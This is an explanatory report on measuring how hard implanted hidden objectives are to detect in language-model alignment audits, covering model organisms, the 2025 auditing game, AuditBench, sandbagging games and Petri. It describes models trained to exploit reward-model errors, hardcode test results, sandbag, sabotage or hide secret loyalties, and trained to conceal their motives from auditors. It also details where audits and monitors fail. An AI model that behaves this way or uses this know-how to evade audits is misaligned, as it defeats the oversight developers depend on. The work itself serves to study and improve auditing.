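# Grading how hard implanted objectives are to detect in language model audits

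## Why audits are tested on models with known hidden objectives

In an alignment audit, auditors try to find out whether an AI model has an undesired objective, meaning something the model works toward that its developers did not intend. The objective is hidden if the model's ordinary answers do not reveal it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such audits before it releases a new model. Other people can check the evidence when auditors find something, but when they find nothing, it is unclear whether the model has no hidden objective or the auditors missed it.

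Researchers measure how often auditors miss hidden objectives by training models to have one and giving them to auditors who do not know what it is. The results depend heavily on how well the builders hid the objective. To grade detection difficulty, researchers build families of these models, from easy to hard to audit, and measure how the success rate changes.

### Why asking the model is not enough

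Auditors can't rely on simply asking a model whether it has a hidden objective, because a model that has learned to conceal one will answer no, just as a model without one would.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two answers from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The researchers had trained the model to adopt odd habits that it had learned would earn high scores in training. For instance, it gave probabilities as odds as well as percentages, and added film recommendations to answers about photosynthesis. When a user asked about these habits, an early version correctly attributed them to flaws in the scoring system used in its training. The researchers then trained it further to resist such questions. The final version still had the habits, but it answered the same prompt by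 saying that odds are a helpful way to express probability and that documentaries are worth watching.

### Models with a known answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a vast body of text (pretraining), then continue on smaller, chosen data (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training strengthens those that score well. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores come from a reward model, a second AI that has learned to imitate human judgments. Researchers who implant an objective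 often leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra numbers that they add to those weights.

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known undesired behavior or objective, so that they can test methods for finding it. That behavior or objective is the implanted objective, which some papers call a quirk or a hidden behavior. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. *Model organisms of misalignment*, an August 2023 post by Anthropic researchers, argued for creating examples of feared AI failures in the laboratory, partly to see which techniques catch deception that is known to be there.

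Many implanted objectives show only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained a model to favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient in a medical exam question is a woman, so the patient's gender is the trigger. The expression rate is the share of responses that show the implanted behavior when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues also measure how often the behavior appears without the trigger. They want that rate to be low, because a model that diagnoses arthritis in every patient also has a high expression rate but has not learned the intended bias.

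### Three families of auditing method

Suppose a model keeps putting chocolate into recipes where it does not belong, and an auditor wants to know why.

A behavioral method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor might ask for a hundred recipes, count how many include chocolate, then vary the wording of the request to see what changes the count.

An auditor using an internal method reads or changes the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into "features" that each tend to respond to a recognizable topic. If the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, for example, the auditor can look at which features are active at that point and check for any that seem unrelated to omelettes.

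In a data-based method, the auditor searches the model's training text for anything that could have taught the habit.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used all three families on one model. A "red team" at Anthropic built the model behind a strict information barrier, and four "blue teams" of researchers tried to work out what was wrong with it without knowing how it had been trained.

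The red team started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was that they give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The red team then generated many documents (blog posts, academic papers, webinar transcripts) that treated these errors as established fact, and trained the model on them. After this training, the model knew about the errors but did not yet exploit them. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit 47 of the 52.

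The finished model also exploited the remaining five, which served as the check, and new errors that the researchers described to it only at test time. The only link between adding chocolate to an omelette and recommending a film after a science question is that, in the invented documents, reward models rate both highly. So the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. At first it readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it never to admit the reason for its behavior, in part by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

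The blue teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. One team received no training data, while the others could use a representative sample. After the teams had investigated freely, the red team gave them one of the 52 behaviors and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to identify the exploitation of reward-model errors as the root cause and list the 52 behaviors.

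*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes several methods the teams tried. They found many odd habits by chatting with the model. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors wrote the opening of the model's answer as private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid discussing reward models.

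Three teams won, each because it found the small part of the training data that described the invented errors. A team could then read the list of errors in those documents or ask the model to list all the reward-model biases it could. The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an assistant with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that responded most strongly to training text about reward-model errors.

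The researchers came to doubt that this result showed an advantage for internal methods. They later ran an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by closeness of meaning to a query, with the same sentence, and it found the incriminating documents just as well. The internal method was more useful on a harder query. Searching the data for text resembling a chocolate omelette recipe returns recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe relate to reward-model errors, and by switching these features on and off, the researchers established that they caused the model to include chocolate.

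The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed, and that lack of access was probably decisive in this game. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams, and points out that a real model's data may contain no small subset that explains everything. The invented documents may have helped the other methods too. In a comment on the forum post about the work, Sam Marks notes that the model had read many explicit statements about language models exploiting these errors, which may have made it better able to describe its own motive. When given an empty prompt and left to write freely, the model revealed information about the errors in 2.4% of its texts. Marks expects that figure to drop to about zero if the documents had been part of pretraining.

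### What one game leaves unknown

Three wins in four attempts are too little data to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if every team had the same chance of winning, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%, and their chances differed because their access did. More human attempts on the same model are hard to get, because an auditor who knows the hidden objective cannot repeat the test.

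AI agents can play the same auditing game many times, as they did in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up project by Anthropic researchers. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had also developed the agents on this game. Even so, the rates differ widely for the same audited model. A detection rate, the share of audits that correctly identify the implanted objective, therefore depends on both the auditor and the model.

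Every team in the game investigated the same model, which had an implanted objective. The game therefore also did not measure the false positive rate, the share of audits of models without an implanted objective that report one.

The largest gap is that the game used only one model, so it tested auditing at only one level of difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama with the same invented documents and retried a behavioral method in which the model continues a text that describes the assistant from the outside. This method had revealed the reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but it almost never did so on the replica.

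Other auditing games vary in difficulty. In an easy one, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated agent took no more than two hours to identify all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and to clear two benign ones. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal their objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors had to spot models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, and the builders tried to defeat them. The auditors misjudged most of the models, including innocent ones. The games also differ in the objective, the base model, the auditors, the time allowed and the criteria for success, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from concealment.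 Larger collections, such as the 56 models built for AI auditors in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), make controlled comparisons possible.

### What a clean audit is worth

The detection rate matters because it determines how much reassurance a clean result can give. Developers already rely on such results. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited the 2025 game as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be hiding misaligned goals.

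Let *o* be the odds, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective: the probability that it has one divided by the probability that it does not. Let *s* be the probability that the audit finds the objective if it exists, and suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. A model with a hidden objective then passes with probability 1 − *s*, and a model without one always passes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

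odds after a clean audit = *o* × (1 − *s*) / 1 = *o*(1 − *s*)

If a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden objective, then *o* = 0.25. A clean audit with *s* = 0.9 lowers the odds to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%, while one with *s* = 0.2 lowers them only to 0.2, a probability of about 17%. Eleven clean audits at *s* = 0.2 would lower the odds slightly more than one at *s* = 0.9, but only if their misses were independent. Auditors who use the same methods on the same model are likely to miss for the same reason.

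False alarms make a clean result even weaker evidence. With a false positive rate *f*, the odds become *o*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). When *f* equals *s*, the odds stay at *o*, so the audit provides no information.

Detection rates of 0.9 and 0.2 both lie inside the range that fits three wins in four. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has to average the chances of a miss, 0.1 and 0.8. Using that average, 0.45, in the formula gives a probability of about 10% that the model in the example has a hidden objective. The formula also needs *s* to be the detection rate for the kind of objective the model might really have, which may be harder to find than anything researchers have implanted. Anyone making a safety argument therefore needs to know how *s* falls as objectives get harder to find.

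A property of a model organism that builders can vary, and that may change the detection rate, is a difficulty dimension. The main ones are these:

- The trigger can be common or rare, simple or complex.
- The expression rate can be high, or so low that the behavior often fails to appear even when the trigger is there.
- The behavioral footprint, the range of situations in which the objective changes what the model does, can be wide or narrow.
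- Builders can add more or less concealment training, extra training that makes the model less likely to reveal its objective.
- They can implant the objective with example conversations that show the behavior (transcript distillation) or with invented documents that describe the model as having it (synthetic document fine-tuning).
- The training data can contain plain traces of the objective or only faint ones.
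- The model itself can be small or large.

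## Building a family of models that differ in one respect at a time

To find out how any one of these dimensions affects the detection rate, builders need model organisms that differ only in that dimension. They can't fully achieve this, because changing one property tends to change others. But they can choose which properties to hold steady, measure them in every finished model, and discard the models that miss the target values.

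### Writing the trigger and the reaction

The builder first writes the objective down as a trigger and a reaction. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models of about a billion parameters three harmless quirks of this form. When the topic is military, the model brings up submarines. When the topic is food, it favors Italian dishes. When the topic is cake, it gives false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F.

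The base model should not already show the behavior being implanted. One untrained model mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers to military prompts, but showed each of the other two reactions only about 3% of the time. An expression rate of 25% after training would therefore be a small increase for submarines but a large one for cake.

A precise trigger also allows a closely matched control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five organisms that misbehave only when their standing instructions say that nobody reviews their answers. One of them goes along with logical errors in the user's reasoning. The training prompts come in pairs that differ in a single clause, with "All interactions are audited for safety before delivery" in one and "Interactions reach the user unfiltered" in the other. Each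 organism has a control trained on the same user messages but always with good answers. The match is imperfect because the controls saw only about half as many training examples.

### Three ways to implant the objective

To get conversations for transcript distillation in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues told a Claude model to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant that had the behavior and would never admit to it. Another model generated 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones where the behavior should not appear, and held short conversations with the role-player. The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on those conversations and on 3,000 ordinary ones. In later tests, the target showed the behavior when told only that it was PRISM-4.

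Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on documents that describe a behavior, without demonstrations of it. For each AuditBench behavior, a model wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. A second model expanded this material into 40,000 documents. After training on them, the target model behaved as the documents describe whenever it was told to be PRISM-4.

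For DPO on the cake quirk, Szablewski and colleagues generated two answers to each question, identical except for one baking fact, and marked the answer with the false fact as preferred. The false fact is therefore all that the model can learn to prefer.

However, DPO controls only the gap in probability between the two responses, so the preferred one can still become unlikely. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. Their training loss included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. When they removed it, the average expression rate fell from 63% to 17%, and 43% of the responses contained no readable answer.

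The implanting method itself affects how easily auditors find the objective, so a family that grades some other dimension should use one method throughout.

### Contrast examples

Training only on examples that contain the trigger tends to make the trigger too broad. Builders therefore add contrast examples, which pair an ordinary response with an input that resembles the trigger but lacks an essential part of it.

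Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured the effect of these examples. Their organism encourages a user to take extreme action, but only if the user holds extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. Some contrast examples involved that politician but a user without such views, while others kept the extreme views and changed the politician. The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model behaved when trained with and without the contrast examples.

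| | With contrast examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the behavior when the trigger is present | 69.5% | 77% |
| Behaves normally when the extreme views are absent | 98.5% | 78% |
| Behaves normally when the politician is a different one | 100% | 81% |

The errors in the last row were mostly about politicians from a similar political camp. The model seems to have learned loyalty to the camp rather than to the person. Leaving out the contrast examples had therefore changed the objective and made it affect more of the model's behavior, although the builders had meant to implant the same objective.

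Contrast examples need careful design. In their medical model organisms, Wang and colleagues made the biased answer to an exam question the correct one in half of the trigger examples. If it were always correct, the model could learn to answer correctly and ignore the patient's age, but if it were never correct, the model would lose much of its medical ability.

### Adding concealment without disturbing the behavior

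Sheshadri and colleagues trained concealment in a second LoRA adapter while the first stayed frozen, then added the two together. This suits a graded family because builders can pair the same implanted behavior with different amounts of concealment. Concealment training can weaken the behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior into the second stage. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which rebuilds four of the AuditBench behaviors, also keeps demonstrations in that stage.

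### Matching expression and leakage

The expression rate is measured on prompts that contain the trigger. Its counterpart, the leakage rate, is the share of responses that show the behavior when the trigger is absent.

Expression rate and leakage rate both affect what an auditor sees. If five of an auditor's prompts happen to contain the trigger, the behavior is almost certain to appear at least once at an expression rate of 80%, but at 20% it never appears about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even a tiny leakage rate matters, because most of an auditor's prompts do not contain the trigger. With 100 unrelated prompts, a leakage rate of 0.14% gives a 13% chance of seeing the behavior, and a rate of 1% gives a 63% chance. If two variants differ in either rate, that alone could explain why auditors catch one and miss the other.

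Szablewski and colleagues trained each quirk in seven ways and matched the results by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data. They measured expression on 435 trigger prompts and leakage on 1,000 general ones, using a language model as the judge. They first checked the judge against labeled examples and found it was right 99% of the time on cake and submarines but only 89% on Italian food, where it is less clear what counts as a preference. Most variants ended up within six points of a reference model's expression rate. With 435 prompts per model, two models with identical true rates can easily differ by six points through sampling error, so a closer match would mean little.

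Getting three models to express the cake quirk at similar rates took different amounts of data: 960 documents for one, 2,688 preference pairs for another and 3,584 transcripts for the third. Builders have to choose whether to equalize behavior or data, and a study of detection should equalize behavior, since that is what auditors can observe.

Variants can match on expression and still not be comparable. Szablewski and colleagues gave ordinary outputs from each model to an AI investigator that had not been told the quirk. It usually found nothing, but it did moderately well on the submarine models trained on documents. Those models' expression rates matched the others', but their leakage rates, 1.0% and 2.0%, were the highest from any of the seven training methods on that base model, which may explain the investigator's success. The researchers excluded them from the main comparison.

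General prompts are also a poor test of whether the trigger is precise. Lamerton and Roger found that each model's predictions on ordinary chats had barely drifted from the base model's, both with and without contrast examples. The difference between the models appeared only on near misses, which are prompts that almost match the trigger. For an AuditBench organism that praises the work of Anthropic's researchers, Kane and colleagues wrote near misses by taking a request for feedback from someone at Anthropic and changing the employer to OpenAI. Leakage should be measured on both general prompts and near misses.

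### Checking the rest of the model

Training can damage a model in ways that neither rate measures. Wang and colleagues propose comparing each organism with its base model on five criteria.

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Expression rate, and the rate on the same kind of question without the trigger |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, and on questions from the organism's own field |
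| Chat quality | Grades that a judge model gives to its replies |
| Naturalness of reasoning | How often a judge can tell its written reasoning on math problems from the base model's |
| Naturalness of activations | Share of words decoded from the change in its activations that relate to the objective |

They set pass marks for behavior and convert the other criteria to scores on which 1.0 means indistinguishable from the base model. For reasoning, if *d* is the share of texts that the judge attributes correctly, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. A judge who is right half the time is doing no better than chance, so the score is 1.0. At 75% it drops to 0.5. For activations, they average the difference between the two models over the opening words of 10,000 web passages unrelated to the objective. If this average still yields words about the objective, it would be unrealistically easy to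 detect with methods that examine the model's internals.

Damage can make an audit easier, because strange writing attracts attention, or harder, because a model that has lost the ability to explain its answers gives an auditor less to work with. Among the medical organisms with a racial bias, an internal tool detected more of the bias in those that kept more medical accuracy. Among those with a gender bias, it detected less in the ones with better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they run in opposite directions, so builders can't apply a standard correction for damage afterwards and have to keep the models' scores similar across the family.

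Mixing ordinary chats into the training data, which many builders do to keep the model normal, can make its reasoning less natural. This happened in all six comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran, because the model picked up the style of the chat data. In one case it used bullet points in 11.1% of its reasoning texts, against 1.5% for the base model. They advise against mixing in chats by default, and prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning because it preserved more of the base model's medical accuracy.

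Faults in the training data can be harder to anticipate. After building the first AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of them continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. Of 2,240 transcripts with this fault, 2,235 came from models trained with the same one of two concealment methods. On average, 11.2% of the examples in that method's data had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Comparing the two methods would therefore partly have meant comparing faulty data with sound data. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. On a test for this fault, the worst model's rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

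An organism that hides knowledge must also be checked to confirm that it still has the knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately do badly on hard security vulnerabilities, and tests whether they can still describe those vulnerabilities accurately. None of the models fully passed, in part because the base model could not reliably find the vulnerabilities either.

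### Turning the behavior down

Wang and colleagues repair some of the damage by blending the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − *q*)W_base + *q*W_trained

The builder can set the weights to W = W_base + *q*Δ, where Δ = W_trained − W_base is the change that training made. This gives the base model at *q* = 0 and the trained model at *q* = 1. With a LoRA adapter, the builder only has to multiply the adapter's update by *q*.

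They use *q* to make organisms more realistic, but it could also control how subtle they are. A single training run would yield a series of models with the same objective, data and random choices during training, but with steadily weaker versions of what the model had learned.

Setting *q* requires calibration, because the behavior does not weaken in proportion to it. In one of the age-bias organisms, the expression rate was 72% at *q* = 1 and no lower at *q* = 0.8. It fell below the 60% pass mark only at *q* = 0.6 and under. Lowering *q* across the full tested range raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

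A lower *q* also shrinks everything that training changed, including the traces that internal methods look for. If such a method fails at a low *q*, the cause could be the rarer behavior or the fainter traces. The flat part of the curve can help separate the two. Between *q* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the weight change shrinks by a fifth while the behavior's frequency holds steady, so a drop in detection there would not come from rarer behavior.

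### Checking that there is something to find

If a model does not show its objective, an auditor who reports nothing has not clearly made a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each AuditBench model on 50 scenarios and found that every Llama version showed its behavior more than the untrained model did. Kane and colleagues preregistered a stricter standard for 13 of the smaller Qwen versions. Each version had to show the behavior on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its gap over the untrained model had to be above 20 percentage points.

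Only seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included the organisms for flattery, deference to mistaken users and secret loyalty to Russian interests. An organism could fail because it rarely showed the behavior or because the untrained model behaved in much the same way. The prompts and the judge also differed from those in the original test, so the implanting may have worked in some of the six.

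Excluding models that don't demonstrably show their implanted behavior can change a detection rate a great deal. Suppose seven of 13 models show it, and auditors identify the objective in five of those seven and in none of the others. The detection rate is 38% over all 13 models but 71% over the seven.

A 50% threshold would be wrong for a graded family, though, because it would exclude the subtle models that the family is meant to provide. Even the weakest model organism should still show the behavior reliably more often than the base model, on enough prompts to be sure of the difference.

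### A plan for a small family

Suppose a team wants to know how the expression rate affects behavioral audits. It picks three objectives, so that the result doesn't depend on a single quirk, and the base model shows each of them less than 5% of the time. The team trains two organisms for each objective, shuffling the data differently for each one but using the same implanting method and the same kinds of contrast example throughout. The order of the data can matter, since the expression rate ranged from 23% to 30% when Szablewski and colleagues trained one set of cake models three times.

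The team trains these six organisms to an expression rate of about 80%, then lowers *q* in small steps and measures the rate at each step. It keeps the versions with rates closest to 50% and 20%. It also trains six controls on the same prompts and the same number of examples, but with ordinary answers throughout.

| Level | Expression rate | How the team makes it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | About 80% | Full training, *q* = 1 | 6 |
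| Medium | About 50% | Same organisms, lower *q* | 6 |
| Weak | About 20% | Same organisms, lower *q* still | 6 |
| Control | Same as the base model | Same prompts, ordinary answers | 6 |

That makes 24 models from 12 training runs. The team fixes its acceptance rules before any audit begins. Each organism must come within six points of its target on at least 400 trigger prompts. It may show the behavior at most once in 1,000 unrelated prompts, and rarely on near misses. The leakage limit must hold at full strength, because lowering *q* would probably reduce leakage too, and the levels would then differ in both rates. The scores for the broad knowledge exam, chat quality and the two kinds of naturalness must all be at least 0.95, a level that Wang and colleagues' blended organisms reached on average for each bias.

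To study concealment as well, the team would make a second version of every organism and control with concealment training, for 48 models in all. The controls need this training too because an auditor could otherwise tell organisms from controls by the training's side effects, without finding any objective.

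## Measuring how often an audit succeeds

To measure how often audits succeed, researchers have to audit each model in a family of model organisms many times and score every attempt by the same rule. AuditBench, the suite of 56 models, includes an AI auditor and a scoring rule.

### The suite and a single run

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model inserts coded messages about AI welfare into its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data.

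The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B twice, once by transcript distillation and once by synthetic document fine-tuning. They then trained two versions of each resulting model to conceal its behavior, using a different method for each, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. For both versions, an AI attacker elicited confessions from a model that was role-playing the behavior, and another AI rewrote the confessions as innocent answers. The researchers trained one version on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses separate examples of good and bad responses, so the original confessions could serve as examples of what not to say. Averaged over tools, the detection rate ranged from 22.2% for the hardest of the four training combinations to 51.3% for the easiest.

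The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The researchers tell it that they have planted one specific behavior in the target and that its task is to identify it. It can write the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), send messages and hold long conversations. It keeps a research log and writes a file on each suspected quirk, with quotations, the likely trigger and similar prompts that had no effect. It also receives automated messages with instructions to keep looking even if it feels certain.

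The agent stops once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), not counting what its tools return. It then cuts its list of guesses to at most ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the list with the true description of the implanted behavior and marks the run a success if any guess strongly implies that behavior. The researchers ran this procedure 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

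### What the tools added

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. Three of these tools are simple ways to get a model to say things it would not say as an assistant. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of the reply, and may write like the users in its training data. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format.

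Each of the three also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second AI wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all through the target and gave the agent every result.

| Added to chat | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
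| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is one of five internal tools in the comparison. It shifts the target's activations in a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers, and shows the agent the steered reply beside the normal one. The other four are a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two ways of turning activations into words. Some helped on the easier models, but none matched the scaffolded tools.

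The plain and scaffolded versions use the same technique, so the gain of 17 to 23 points comes from how the agent applies it. One scaffolded call can return 100 responses, and none of that text counts toward the 25,000-token budget. The budget therefore equalizes how much the agent writes but not how much of the target's output it sees, so some of the gain may come from a larger sample. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which could slightly inflate the tools' results on those models.

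### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most of the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, they pasted a tool's outputs into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the hidden behavior. In another, they told Sonnet 4.5 the true behavior and asked it to judge whether each output would point an auditor toward it. Some tools that did well in such tests helped the agent little. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes for it.

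Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often supplied an opening the target would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also lead agents away from methods that work. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering was worse because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agents followed up on these confessions.

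The third cause is that recognizing evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

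A low detection rate with a tool may therefore mean that Haiku 4.5 could not use the evidence the tool produced. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful scaffolding may matter less as agents improve, so these rates, which come from one small model, probably understate what a stronger auditor could do with the same tools.

### Petri

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the auditor in AuditBench is a different program from Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a general tool for testing how models behave. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations.

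A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a few sentences on what to test, such as whether a model that oversees a company's email will resort to blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model then invents the company, plays the people in it and makes up the results of any tools the target model uses. If a line of attack fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy.

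Rollbacks help auditors find bad behavior but make it harder to measure how often it happens, because one audit may contain several attempts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turned rollbacks off, so each transcript held a single line of conversation of at most 30 auditor turns.

Someone has to decide which Petri scores count as a detection, and the average score alone isn't enough to decide this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that averages depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behavior at all, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If only 10 of its 181 seeds could do so, a model that scored the maximum of 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest would average about 0.06.

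Treutlein and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Anthropic's internal version of Petri to audit their three saboteurs and two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But in the overall report and the average scores, only one saboteur stood out from the benign models, which also showed plenty of odd behavior. A human auditor caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The same transcripts therefore give a detection rate of one in three when judged by the overall report and average scores, and three in three when a human reads the highest-scoring ones.

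Other users count the share of audits above a cutoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share that the judge graded 7 or higher out of 10, based on 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios. The developers first dropped any audit in which the model seemed to know it was being tested, the setup was invalid or the model never reached the moment of decision. Dropping audits that the model recognized makes sense, because good behavior in those audits is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But the rate then applies only to the remaining audits, and the number dropped may differ between models.

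In AuditBench, Petri was one of the tools. It ran about 318 conversations with each target, and the investigator agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious. Most of the standard seeds concern sabotage, and few of the implanted behaviors resemble it. The summaries still raised detection of deference to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but detection of excessive concern for animals fell from 60 to 37.

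### What counts as finding the objective

AuditBench gives credit if any one of ten guesses is right. Suppose there were 100 equally plausible quirks and the agent had learned nothing about the target. A single guess would be right 1% of the time, but ten different guesses would include the right one 10% of the time. Under the instructions, the agent should also finish with close to the maximum number of guesses and keep candidates it is unsure of. A run that counts as a success may therefore contain nine wrong guesses, and in a real audit someone would have to check all ten.

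Researchers could measure how much luck contributes by having the agent audit plain Llama, telling it as usual that there is a quirk, and scoring its guesses against each of the 14 descriptions. They could also report how often the agent's top guess is right.

Success also depends on how exact a guess has to be. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An auditor might report that it behaves oddly when Anthropic comes up, that it gives too much praise, or that it praises Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The first answer identifies only a topic and the second only a behavior, while the third gives both the behavior and its trigger. AuditBench's judge has instructions to reject vague answers, but whether a partly right guess "strongly implies" the behavior is still a case-by-case judgment.

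Lamerton and Roger set a stricter rule for the model with a secret loyalty to a politician. They instructed their judge to count a confession only if it named the politician, the kind of user who triggers the behavior, and what the model then does. In the 2025 auditing game, a team had to explain why the model behaved as it did, which AuditBench does not require. Success rates under these different rules can't be compared. A study of difficulty could score each report separately for topic, behavior, trigger and motive to show which part auditors miss as the models get harder to audit.

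### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models have an implanted behavior, and the agent knows that there is one to find, so the suite can't be used to measure a false positive rate. Measuring one would require adding models with no implanted behavior and allowing the agent to report that it found nothing. Under the current instructions, the agent would report an implanted behavior in those models too.

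Other experiments show that a model with no implanted objective can easily appear to have one. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri full details of the politician and the trigger, had it audit their models, and then read the transcripts themselves. They saw loyal-looking behavior in 40% of 20 audits of their smallest trained model, and in 70% of 20 audits of the same model without the training. They also checked by hand all 106 responses that the AI judge had flagged in their simpler tests, which used fixed prompts, and confirmed only 71.

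Kane and colleagues made a similar comparison between their five organisms and matched controls. They tried ten attacks meant to draw out hidden behavior, with 100 responses per model for each attack. The organisms showed the behavior no more often than the controls did. Without controls, an auditor might have counted any responses that showed the behavior as detections.

In their own method, they train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, then check whether the model picks up the behavior more readily than a control does. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five organisms showed their hidden behavior more strongly than their controls did. However, the method only tests a guess, because the auditor must already suspect the right sort of behavior. Its success rate therefore measures something different from the detection rate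 in AuditBench.

In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors won only if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every benign one, so false alarms counted against them. The builders gave two of the three benign models strange habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The third was a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing, so that it looked like a larger model performing badly. In the first phase, the auditors put all three benign models above 90%, and the only model they were confident was fit to deploy was in fact sandbagging.

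The false positive rate determines what an alarm is worth. With prior odds *o*, detection rate *s* and false positive rate *f* as before,

odds after an alarm = *o* × *s* / *f*

If *o* is again 0.25 and *s* is 0.6, an alarm raises the probability from 20% to 60% when *f* is 0.1, but only to 33% when *f* is 0.3.

### How much the runs can show

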